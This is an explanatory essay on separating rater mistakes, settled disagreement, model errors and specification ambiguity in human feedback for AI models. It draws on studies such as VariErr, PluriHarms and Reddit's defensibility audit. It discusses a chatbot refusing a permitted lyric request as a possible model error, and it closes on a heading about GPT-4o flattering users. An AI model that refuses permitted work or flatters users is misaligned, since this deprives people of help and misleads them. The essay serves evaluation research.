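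Information about raters' backgrounds is harder to collect, since it raises privacy concerns and is useful only in large amounts. But it can reveal patterns that individual ratings don't. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. But they estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population's beliefs about it. With five raters per reply, a team can look for differences between groups across many replies, but it can't tell what any group thinks of a particular reply.

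### Answers with no settled view behind them

The second question on the form asks for an opinion about a rule, and some raters won't have one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have never thought about. The researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot, so it depends on what the question brings to mind.

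The researchers looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In 44 cases, someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They picked the cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends on their own reading of each exchange.

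In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is, and the wording of the request affected their ratings. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it.

In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the resulting policy stricter, but not necessarily better. A rater who gives everything 100 is perfectly consistent, which may explain part of the gap in scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

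A feedback form should let raters say they have no firm view, and should show some of them the same item again later. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a team can't screen for it when hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items can help, but repeats won't expose a rater who misreads a word such as "helpful" the same way every time.

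### What reading behaviour reveals

A team can also watch how raters reach their verdicts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the PreferRead dataset, which contains 1,000 pairs of replies. The text was blurred, and raters moved the mouse over it to uncover it. Three people judged which reply in each pair was more helpful, and their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25.

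Raters often skipped the ends of replies, especially those they rejected. This is a problem for diagnosing flags, because a rater who stops early can flag a reply for lacking something that its last paragraph contains. Overall, however, skipping didn't predict disagreement, as raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words and those who disagreed had covered 57%.

Rereading was more informative. Raters who reread part of the material were more likely to agree with one another, while those who went back and forth between the two replies were more likely to disagree. De Langis and colleagues interpret the back-and-forth as indecision, but it could equally come from a vague criterion or from two replies of similar quality. Disagreeing raters also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, but that difference is far too small to identify the cause of any single flag.

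Uncovering text with a mouse slows raters down, and some in the pilot complained about it. Most teams could settle for logging the time spent and whether the end of the reply appeared on the screen. That would catch some verdicts on text the rater never saw, with almost no extra effort.

### A form and a sampling plan

A full form could have five questions:

| | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
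| 1 | Which rule does your judgment rest on? | A rule from the list, or "no rule covers this" |
| 2 | Does the reply break that rule? Tick every answer a careful reader could defend. | Breaks it; does not break it; cannot tell |
| 3 | If you cannot tell, why not? | Part of the conversation is missing; I lack the expertise; the rule is unclear |
| 4 | Is the rule right for this case, whatever the reply did? | Right; wrong; no firm view |
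| 5 | Which words decided your verdict, and why? | A quotation and a sentence |

A rater who chooses "no rule covers this" skips to question 5, and a rater with complaints under two rules answers separately for each rule. The software records the rater's code, the rules version, the question order and the reading log.

The three raters who disliked the reply about voting would now give different answers:

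| Rater | Rule | Breaks it? | Rule right here? | Words and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | State facts accurately | Yes | Right | Quotes the tax rate and gives the correct one |
| Second | Do not recommend a party | No | Wrong | "She asked for a recommendation and should get one." |
| Third | Do not recommend a party | Yes | Right | Quotes a sentence that only describes a tax plan |

A colleague can check the first and third answers against the reply in a minute or two, but checking the second requires talking to the rater and the people who wrote the rule.

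Few teams can afford this for every reply. Suppose one has 5,000 replies a month and can pay for a short form on each, with a verdict, a rule and "cannot tell", plus 1,000 full forms. It might divide the full forms like this:

| Use | Replies | Full forms per reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all replies | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Random sample of flagged replies | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| New raters for the replies that divided people most | 25 | 8 | 200 |
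| Same rater and reply, a few weeks later | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The first sample can catch problems that the short form missed, and it shows how often each cause occurs across all replies. The second supplies enough flags to study. If the team combines the two to estimate overall rates, it has to give flagged replies less weight, because the combined sample includes far more of them than a random sample would.

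The third row follows advice in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) to assign more raters to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear ones. The same study found that models often underestimate how strongly people will disagree about an item, so the team picks these replies by how the first five raters split. The team should then measure disagreement using only the eight new raters, because some replies will have divided the first five by chance and including those ratings would exaggerate the disagreement.

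It would also distort any comparison with a judge model. GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge content better than people did on code summaries that had divided human raters. But when He, Shan and colleagues replaced the model with a human rater who had played no part in selecting the summaries, that person appeared to have the same advantage.

The numbers in the plan are only a starting point. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot in which the team examines whether each disagreement came from the task, the instructions or personal judgment. If most raters in the pilot choose "the rule is unclear", the team should fix the rule before paying for the other forms.

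## Ruling out mistakes by the raters

The rater who mistook a description of a tax plan for an endorsement would probably withdraw the flag on a second reading. Slips like this are easy to fix because nobody has to change the model or the rule. They are harder to recognise, because a rater whose flag the others reject may have noticed something they missed, or may want a different rule. Researchers therefore compare raters with themselves, by asking them to review their own reasons or by showing them the same item twice.

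### Asking raters to review their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, built a dataset called VariErr to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Raters read a short passage and a statement, then decided whether the passage makes the statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. The researchers drew 500 items from a collection in which earlier raters had disagreed about every item. The work had three steps:

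1. Four raters (master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) independently labelled all 500 items. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote one sentence to explain each choice. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs for each item, without names and with their own included. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which produced 4 × 1,933 = 7,732 validity judgments.
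3. The researchers looked at how each author had judged their own explanations. They counted a label as an error for that item if no author upheld their own explanation for it.

In one example, the passage says a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and raters judged the statement that preprints can cost as much as 5 dollars. Two raters left the statement open because the passage gives only the lowest price, one called it false, and one called it true. In the second round, the last two rejected their own explanations, so "false" and "true" both count as errors. But two of the other three raters accepted the explanation for "false", so a vote among them would have kept a label that its own author had given up.

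| Pairs kept | Number | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,933 | 0.35 |
| Upheld by their own author | 1,712 | 0.50 |
| Upheld by at least two of the other three raters | 1,601 | 0.69 |

Counting each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels were errors. The rise in agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 suggests that mistakes caused a fair amount of the disagreement, but items still had an average of 1.5 labels, so plenty of variation remained. The 0.69 is less informative because removing explanations that colleagues reject will almost inevitably raise agreement, whether or not the explanations were mistaken.

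The second round also doesn't distinguish correcting a slip from being persuaded. Someone who drops a label after reading a better argument may have judged carefully the first time and then changed their mind. A team could tell these apart by asking for a fresh verdict before showing any reasons. It should save the full procedure for disputed flags, because each VariErr rater spent about 41 hours on the two rounds. Together, the raters spent roughly 20 minutes on each item.

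### What automatic detectors find

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether automated methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision scores each ranking, and a score of 100 means that every error came before every valid label.

| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
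| Datamaps (how readily a small model learns each label) | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4, scoring the raters' explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four raters | 40.8 | 42 |
| Fewest approvals from the other three raters | 46.5 | 47 |

Using Datamaps to break ties between labels with equal votes from the four raters did better still, at 50.4. So a cheap detector can improve on the results from human votes even if it performs badly alone.

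The false alarms matter more for sorting flags. Of the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked most suspicious, 54 were valid, and most of those belonged to items with several valid answers. Automatically deleting all 100 would have removed more valid labels than errors, and most of the valid labels lost would have reflected legitimate differences.

Later work tried to do without the human explanations. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had open models write explanations for every possible label and then score them. The best result came from Llama 3.3 70B, with an average precision of 26.8 and 31 errors in its top 100. That beats Datamaps but not GPT-4, which could read the raters' own explanations. The smaller models did about as well as random order. All of these models are now old, and a current one may do much better. It would still have to guess which labels a particular person would withdraw, and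 the item alone may not reveal that.

Zuo and colleagues also trained a small model to predict how 100 crowdworkers would label new items. Removing labels that Llama had rejected raised the model's F1 score, a measure of correct classification, from 0.62 to 0.68, while removing labels that human annotators had withdrawn lowered it to 0.61. This doesn't prove that Llama found more real mistakes than the annotators did, because the crowdworkers' votes contain mistakes too. The Llama-based cleaning also made the small model slightly worse at predicting the full spread of votes.

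*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) goes further and replaces suspicious labels. The method puts an item and its existing label among the examples in a model's prompt, then asks the model to label that same item. If the model's answer differs from the existing label, the answer replaces it. The method was developed for subjective tasks such as recognising emotions and moral judgments, and the paper reports support from human evaluations. Replacing flags automatically is risky because the model's answer may also differ from a sincere but unusual opinion. It would be safer to show the raters the mismatched cases again.

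### How much disagreement comes from slips

Having raters judge the same item twice provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should measure raters' agreement with themselves as well as with each other. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 papers reporting self-agreement among more than 80,000 in a large archive of language research. There is also no accepted rule for how long to wait between the two ratings.

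The time between ratings matters because people may remember their earlier answers. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people judged some of the same images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, compared with about 0.67 between different people. They agreed with their own earlier scores more than with other people's, but far from perfectly.

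*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed how to use this kind of data to separate slips from lasting differences. A rater's settled view, which the paper calls the primary label, is the label that person would give most often if they could judge the item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers.

Suppose raters answer yes or no to whether a reply breaks a rule. They reverse themselves on 10% of repeated items, and two different raters disagree on 30%. Let p be the chance that a verdict departs from the rater's settled view. A reversal happens when exactly one of the two verdicts departs from it:

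2p(1 − p) = 0.10, so p ≈ 0.053

Two raters with the same settled view will also disagree only when exactly one of them slips, which again happens 10% of the time. If their settled views differ, they will disagree the other 90% of the time, since a single slip makes their verdicts match. Let d be the share of cases in which settled views differ:

0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.1 + 0.8d = 0.3, so d = 0.25

Settled views therefore differ in 25% of cases. For 1,000 pairs of verdicts, the numbers look like this:

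| Settled views | Pairs | Verdicts disagree | Verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Match | 750 | 75 | 675 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

Three-quarters of the visible disagreements reflect a settled difference. Subtracting 10% from 30% would have given 20%, which is too low because it ignores cases where a slip hides a settled difference.

This result depends on several assumptions, including that slips are independent. If raters remember their first answers, they will look more reliable than they are. If the true reversal rate were 20%, for example, the same 30% disagreement would mean that settled views differ in only 17% of cases. If raters learn more about the task or change their minds between the two ratings, they will look less reliable than they are, because the calculation would count those changes as slips.

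The calculation also assumes that a rater is as likely to flag a good reply by accident as to miss a bad one. But raters who skim long replies might miss problems much more often than they flag good replies by accident.

Slip rates also need to be similar across items and raters. Suppose half the items are easy, with 2% reversals and 10% disagreement, and half are hard, with 18% and 50%. The averages are still 10% and 30%, but calculating each half separately gives settled differences of 8% and 50%, or 29% overall. Gordon and colleagues handle this by grouping items by how contested they are. The repeated items also need to resemble the rest of the work. If a team repeats only easy items as attention checks, it will underestimate the slip rate and overestimate the settled differences.

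Small samples add more uncertainty. With the 100 repeats in the sampling plan above, an observed reversal rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%. So even if the 30% figure is exact, settled differences could be anywhere from 20% to 27%.

Gordon and colleagues devised their method to test classifiers, programs that sort comments into categories such as toxic and non-toxic. Measured against one combined verdict per comment, toxicity classifiers had reached 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the researchers removed estimated slips and compared predictions with each rater's settled view, even a program that always predicted the majority verdict could score only 0.73. Much of the disagreement about toxicity therefore did not come from slips.

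They also estimate slips without repeats, by checking how well similar raters' verdicts predict each person's own. For the toxicity data, this method gave an average slip rate of 16%, compared with 12% from real repeats. It works poorly for people with unusual opinions, because a view that nobody else shares looks like a slip. A team that wants to protect minority views should therefore pay for repeat ratings.

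### One true answer, or one for each rater

The calculation above estimates how many differences are settled, but a settled difference can have several sources. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a more detailed model based on the way survey researchers treat measurement error:

tendency to give a label = true value + item difficulty + rater's stable tendency + momentary noise

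A standard statistical function then turns this tendency into a probability. The researchers illustrate the three sources of error with claims that raters must mark as true, false or unverifiable.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Item difficulty | A claim says that a study proves coffee cures depression. It is false, but two raters both call it unverifiable because the wording confuses them. |
| Stable tendency | A rater with little medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and broken bones. |
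| Momentary noise | A rater correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects the same claim later while distracted. |

To reduce rating mistakes, Chew and colleagues suggest clearer guidelines and pilot tests for difficult items, practice rounds for raters' stable tendencies, and shorter sessions with breaks for momentary noise in their ratings.

This version assumes that each item has one true answer. In a variant for more subjective tasks, each rater has their own true value for an item, made up of a shared part and a personal deviation. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and neither is making a mistake. An error is then a verdict that doesn't match the rater's own standard.

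To choose between the two versions, Chew and colleagues examine who approves whose labels. If approval depends mostly on the item, some items are hard for everyone and a single true answer is plausible. If it depends mostly on the people involved, and some pairs consistently accept each other's labels, individual true values fit better. In VariErr, the variation in approval came from these sources:

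| Source of variation in approval | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Who judged the label | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of author and judge | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual true values describe VariErr better, but these figures look more like a mixture. In their ideal pattern for individual true values, authors and pairings account for far more variation than items do, whereas here items account for about four times as much as pairings. The judge is the largest source of variation, but this may only reflect that some people are stricter than others. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own work, so a tendency to approve one's own labels could produce pairing effects without any shared interpretation. Four raters are also very few for estimating differences between people.

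Another of their results supports the conclusion better. They called an item ambiguous if raters had accepted more than one label for it. Measured against a single consensus answer, labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of being wrong. This is partly circular, because such items have more accepted labels that can differ from the consensus. But measured against the raters' own later judgments, labels on ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of being wrong. Raters were more likely to stand by their answers on items where others disagreed with them, which is hard to explain if most of the disagreement came from slips.

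The same analysis's estimates imply that a typical rater would withdraw about 7% of their own labels, compared with 21% for a rater one standard deviation more self-critical and 2% for a rater one standard deviation less self-critical. This is a weakness of self-review, because a low withdrawal rate can mean either careful work or reluctance to admit mistakes. Before comparing error counts, a team should check how many labels each rater withdraws.

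### Raters who are consistently wrong

Neither self-review nor repeated items can distinguish a rater who always misreads the instructions in the same way from one who holds different values. The DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the model's reply would probably flag the same conversation a month later and uphold the explanation "this contains a slur". In the worked example, such a rater's flags would count towards the 25%, and in Chew's variant the misreading would look like a personal true value.

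Shortcuts can have the same effect. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees described annotators who labelled sentiment by spotting keywords instead of reading carefully. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people can approve each other's labels because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same training examples.

The difference shows up when the rater understands the instructions correctly:

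| What the rater did | Same verdict on a repeat? | Upholds own reason? | After a correct explanation of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimmed the reply | Often not | Usually not | Usually withdraws the flag |
| Misread the rule | Yes | Yes | Withdraws the flag |
| Disagrees with the rule | Yes | Yes | Accepts that the rule says this, and still objects |

A good first step is to ask raters to state the rule in their own words before showing them anything. Paid raters may withdraw a flag just to please a manager who asks whether they are sure, but a wrong paraphrase is evidence that they misunderstood the rule, whether or not they back down. If many raters paraphrase the rule wrongly in the same way, the instructions need fixing.

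Teams can catch misreadings on a larger scale with control items, whose correct answers are already known. For this case, they could include a harmless reply to an offensive message. Anyone who repeatedly flags such replies is probably judging the message instead of the reply. But the items have to test for the mistake in question. Two people interviewed by Harvey and colleagues warned that unrepresentative control items will systematically miss problems. For example, twenty obvious cases about dangerous advice would not catch a rater who confuses the user's words with the model's.

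### When the rater is a model

Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem with judge models, because their verdicts can be almost perfectly repeatable. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice, and the two sets of labels agreed at an alpha of 0.99. Agreement with a GPT model's labels was 0.80. Rerunning a judge can therefore confirm that its verdicts are stable, but it shows almost nothing about whether the judge interprets the rule correctly.

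Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, compare the model's mistakes with those of fresh human raters. Their method applies to ratings on an ordered scale:

1. Take items with reference answers that experts have already agreed on.
2. Have the model rate them using written instructions.
3. Give a sample to two qualified people who had no part in setting the reference answers. They use the same instructions and have no time limit.
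4. Count how often the model and the people miss the reference by one level, and how often by two or more.

A miss by one level suggests a blurred boundary between neighbouring scores. A miss by two or more suggests a misunderstanding of the concept. For each kind of miss, the researchers attribute part of the model's errors to the difficulty of the task:

task-driven errors = model's error rate × people's error rate / (people's error rate + model's error rate)

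One method attributes part of a model judge's error to the task, based on how often people err on it, and the rest to the model. Suppose a judge scores compliance from 1 to 7 and is one level off on 30% of replies, while people are one level off on 20%. The task then accounts for 0.30 × 0.20 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.12, or 12 of the 30 percentage points, and the model accounts for the other 18.

Xu and colleagues tried this on four educational tasks, such as rating the grammar of learners' sentences. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four, and nearly all of the improvement came from a drop in errors attributed to the model. Task-driven errors changed by less than 1%. Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The researchers conclude that better models and prompts can't remove the ambiguity in a task.

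That may be true, but their formula makes this result likely whatever the cause. If the judge in the example improves from 30% to 15% errors, its task-driven errors fall from 12 points to 8.6, while its model-specific errors fall from 18 to 6.4. The formula attributes most of the improvement to the model without any information about which errors disappeared. Because it uses only overall error rates, it would still attribute half of the judge's mistakes to the model if the judge and the people made the same mistakes on the same items.

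Xu and colleagues give more useful advice about the size of the misses, recommending adding examples near the boundary for small misses and redefining the concept for large ones. This advice rests on an exploratory comparison of four tasks and two graduate students. Improving the prompt with 200 labelled examples helped considerably on a task where people mostly missed by one level, but better prompts barely helped on another where people's misses were mostly larger.

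A team can learn more from the same small human test by comparing results item by item. First, it should make sure the judge and the people have the same instructions, as Beesetty's study of maths mistakes showed. If only the judge then misses an item, the team should look for a misreading in the judge's rationale and correct the prompt. If the people also miss it and err in the same direction, the team should check the wording of the rule or the reference answer before replacing the judge.

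## Checking whether the model broke the rule as written

Once a rater has rechecked a flag and stands by it, someone has to compare both the output and the reply the rater wanted with the rule. Vague wording can permit both, and retraining the model won't make the wording clearer.

### Two questions about the text

The justification test therefore has two questions:

1. Could a careful reader justify the output from the specification's text, without adding assumptions?
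2. Could a careful reader justify the opposite output from the same text?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the chorus of a famous song, the model refuses, and a rater flags the refusal. Whether the model broke a rule depends on the rules about lyrics.

| Refusal justified? | Quoting justified? | Rule | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "Do not quote song lyrics." | The model followed the text. The rater may have misread the rule or may object to it, or the authors may not have meant it to go this far. |
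| No | Yes | "Quote short passages of songs, such as a chorus, on request." | Model error |
| Yes | Yes | "Be careful with copyrighted text." | The text leaves the choice open. This is a specification error unless the authors wanted it open. |
| No | No | "Do not quote song lyrics" and "Never refuse a question about music." | The rules contradict each other, or the right reply is something else. |

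The training team should get the case only if the refusal fails and quoting passes.

The test is harder to apply to chatbots than to content moderation, where moderators can usually only remove a post or leave it up. A chatbot could also quote one line or describe what the chorus is about. The reader should test the reply the rater wanted, so the rater has to state it. If neither reply passes, it's worth trying a third before blaming the rules.

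The specification also needs a default for cases that no rule covers. If the default is to help unless a rule forbids it, and no rule covers lyrics, the model should quote the chorus. Without a stated default, each reader will assume their own.

### Reddit's audit of 193,000 decisions

O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work for Reddit, applied a similar test to more than 193,000 moderation decisions in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*. Each Reddit community adds its own rules to the company's. A model had decided whether to remove or approve each piece of content, but its decisions did not affect the live site.

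An auditor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, received the content, the rules, the community's precedents and the decision. It had to explain its reasoning and cite a rule. It then answered an "inverse check", which asks whether the rules could also support the opposite decision. Only after that did it assign one of three levels:

- **Robustly defensible:** a rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
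- **Plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- **Indefensible:** no rule authorises the decision, the content complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning depends on ideas that aren't in the rules.

The researchers calculated two scores from these answers:

Defensibility Index = robustly or plausibly defensible decisions / all decisions

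Ambiguity Index = decisions with a "yes" on the inverse check / all decisions

They reported results for a random sample from 398 communities and a "balanced" sample with extra contested cases.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| F1 score against human labels | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
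| Defensible share of the model's approvals that humans had labelled for removal | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Matched the human label but indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

In the balanced sample, the model disagreed with the human label 6,760 times. The auditor found 1,311 of those decisions (19.4%) indefensible, which the researchers count as model errors, and the other 5,449 (80.6%) defensible. In some of the defensible cases, the model had followed the written rules while the human applied an unwritten norm, and in others the rules supported both decisions. O'Herlihy and Català don't say how many cases fell into each group, although an unwritten norm and an ambiguous rule may need different fixes.

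The paper presents the gap between F1 and the Defensibility Index, 33 to 46.6 percentage points, as its central result. But F1 ignores content that both the model and the humans approved, while the index includes it. A fairer comparison uses the share of all cases in which the model matched the human label. That share was 66% in the balanced sample, so the gap there is about 21 points instead of 33.

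The figures also show why a team shouldn't check only flagged outputs. The auditor rejected about 2,500 decisions in the balanced sample, and nearly half of them matched the human label. It rejected 19% of decisions where the model and the human disagreed and about 9% where they agreed.

### What more detailed rules changed

O'Herlihy and Català also tested how much the auditor's answers depended on how the rules were worded. They took 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community whose moderators have refined its rules for more than a decade, and audited each one against three versions of those rules.

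| Rules shown to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Headings with short descriptions and examples | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Short descriptions accounted for most of the drop in ambiguity. The effect was concentrated in removals, where the Ambiguity Index fell from 32.0% to 10.2%. Removing content requires a rule that authorises it, but content can be approved if it breaks no rule. Chatbot refusals may be similar to removals if the chatbot's default is to help.

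The researchers emphasise that indefensible decisions barely changed as a share of the total, but their number fell by a quarter, from 962 to 722. A team that checks outputs against a summary of its rules could therefore send cases for retraining even though they are defensible under the full text.

The experiment covers only one community, whose rules are unusually mature. It can show that the extra text left the auditor with fewer open cases, but not that the text led the auditor to the decisions the moderators intended.

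### How far to trust the 80.6%

The most obvious weakness is that a model did the auditing. O'Herlihy and Català reply that the auditor doesn't judge whether a decision is good, only whether it follows from explicit rules. They also offer four pieces of evidence that the scores reflect more than the auditor's preferences:

| Their evidence | How much it helps |
|---|---|
| The Defensibility Index is much higher than agreement with human labels. | Very little. They argue that an auditor biased towards the decision model would produce a low index, but such a bias would raise it. |
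| In a survey of 121 people on 30 cases, human ratings of defensibility correlated with the auditor's at 0.66. | This is the best evidence, but 30 cases are too few to show which kinds of rule the auditor misreads. |
| The auditor's answers changed when the rules became more detailed. | It shows that the auditor responds to the text. It could still misread the text consistently. |
| Ambiguous cases also had less stable scores when the auditor ran repeatedly. | Both measurements come from the same model, so they can share its mistakes. |

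An appendix adds to the concern. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as both decision model and auditor when they calibrated a confidence score on the balanced sample, which also produced the 80.6%. They acknowledge that using related models for both jobs can inflate the score, and they leave testing a different auditor to future work.

Counting "plausibly defensible" decisions as correct also raises the Defensibility Index considerably. In reruns of the random sample, the auditor answered "yes" on the inverse check for about 2% of robustly defensible decisions, 60% of plausibly defensible ones and 88% of indefensible ones. Combined with the overall "yes" rate of 22%, those figures imply that between a fifth and a quarter of all decisions were only plausibly defensible. If these were not counted as correct, the index would fall from 92% to about 70%.

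O'Herlihy and Català reply that Reddit keeps its rules flexible on purpose, so that moderators can handle new situations. That is a good reason not to treat every case the rules leave open as a model error. But the model's choice could still be wrong, because moderators may have settled on one reading that the written rules don't mention.

In the same reruns, the Ambiguity Index also counted some model errors as ambiguity. If a model wrongly removes a harmless post, the rules support the opposite decision, so the case counts as "ambiguous" even when the rule is clear. Such indefensible decisions contributed about 7 of the index's 22 percentage points. A team should therefore look at the two answers together for each case, as in the song example, because a "yes" on the inverse check doesn't always mean the wording is unclear.

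The researchers' employer, Reddit, also has an interest in the result. It could automate more moderation if most apparent errors turned out to be defensible, and the paper proposes doing so in communities with a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. O'Herlihy and Català don't discuss this interest directly, although they say Reddit had not put the system into production. Some of their results are also unflattering, since 40 of the 270 communities with enough data had an average Defensibility Index of only 67.7%.

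I think the 80.6% figure is good evidence that disagreement with a human label is a poor measure of model error, but I wouldn't use it as an estimate elsewhere.

A team that copies the method should use an auditor unrelated to the model under test and have people check some of the auditor's verdicts, including the favourable ones. In a stress test, 23 of 77 faulty justifications got past both of the study's automated checks. The hardest to catch were those that cited a real rule but stretched its meaning.

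### When several principles apply

Many specifications contain broad principles that can pull in different directions. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare pairs of replies and ask which reply each principle favours. There are three possibilities:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** principles favour different replies. For someone with a headache, "Take an aspirin" may fit "be helpful" better, while "See a doctor" fits "refer to experts".
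- **Indifference:** no principle favours either reply.

A choice is plainly an error only when it goes against a consensus among the principles. When the principles conflict, the rater or model has to decide which matters more, and when they are indifferent between the options, they give no guidance.

The researchers applied 21 principles to two sets of human preferences about safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o judged which reply each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs of replies. The researchers then measured "arbitrariness", the share of choices that went against a consensus.

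| Who chose | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Three reward models | 21.0–22.9% | 13.1–18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The human figures don't show that raters made mistakes that often, because the raters were never given the principles used to check them. Neither dataset came with a full list, so the researchers borrowed one from another project. A team can avoid this problem by using its own specification. Buyl and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's low figures mostly show that it agrees with itself. Having people judge a sample of the pairs would reduce that problem. The definition of consensus is also generous, because one principle is enough to establish it if the other 20 don't favor either response.

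Two further measures describe choices between conflicting principles. "Supremacy" is how often a rater sides with one principle over another when the two conflict. If "be helpful" and "refer to experts" conflict in 40 pairs and a rater sides with "refer to experts" in 30, its supremacy over "be helpful" is 75%. The researchers combine these results into a ranking of principles, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. "Discrepancy" is the share of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders.

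Reward models trained on the human choices had a discrepancy of 14–21% with the human ranking. Language models trained with those reward models had a discrepancy of 44–71%, no better than before the training. So a reward model can learn people's priorities even when the language model trained with it does not. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, but a team that finds a model error should still check whether the reward model scores the bad reply too highly. If it doesn't, more preference data may not help.

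### The objection that no rule applies itself

The justification test assumes that a reader can tell what the text requires, which can be difficult. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles or roller skates. Hart called the area of doubt around a rule's settled meaning its penumbra. In the penumbra, readers may disagree about whether the model misapplied the rule or the rule was badly drafted.

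Razeghi (2026) argues more broadly in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that even a clearly stated principle can leave open which facts matter, how widely it applies and how much weight it has against other principles. Someone always has to interpret it, and adding more principles won't change that.

This is a good reason to expect borderline cases, but some cases are still clear. Razeghi describes choices against a consensus as "misreading or ignoring the text", which assumes that some readings are wrong. A model that answers a French question in English has broken a rule to reply in the user's language, even though someone had to interpret the rule to say so.

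Repeating an audit shows roughly which cases are borderline. O'Herlihy and Català ran their auditor 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of which they had picked because earlier verdicts had flipped. The auditor consistently found 48 decisions defensible and 8 indefensible. In the other 44 cases, each verdict came up in at least a tenth of the runs, so a single audit would be of little use. Disagreement between different models can also be a sign of unclear rules.

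A team can call something a model error only when independent readers who know the rule agree that the output fails and the alternative passes. It should send other cases to the specification's editors, who may decide the wording is good enough and add an example. This will sometimes misclassify a subtle model error as a drafting problem, but that mistake only takes up some of an editor's time, whereas retraining on a disputed reading changes the model.

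Some documents deliberately leave more to judgment. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with cultivating good judgment. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that rules make behaviour more predictable and testable but can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations". A team testing outputs against such a document should expect more cases where both replies can be justified.

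Razeghi also warns against testing only stored replies. A model that would now ask a clarifying question can't do so in a test that only lets it choose between two old answers. Buyl and colleagues' figures have this limitation, so they don't show how often current models face conflicts in use. Flags on a model's own recent outputs are better evidence.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

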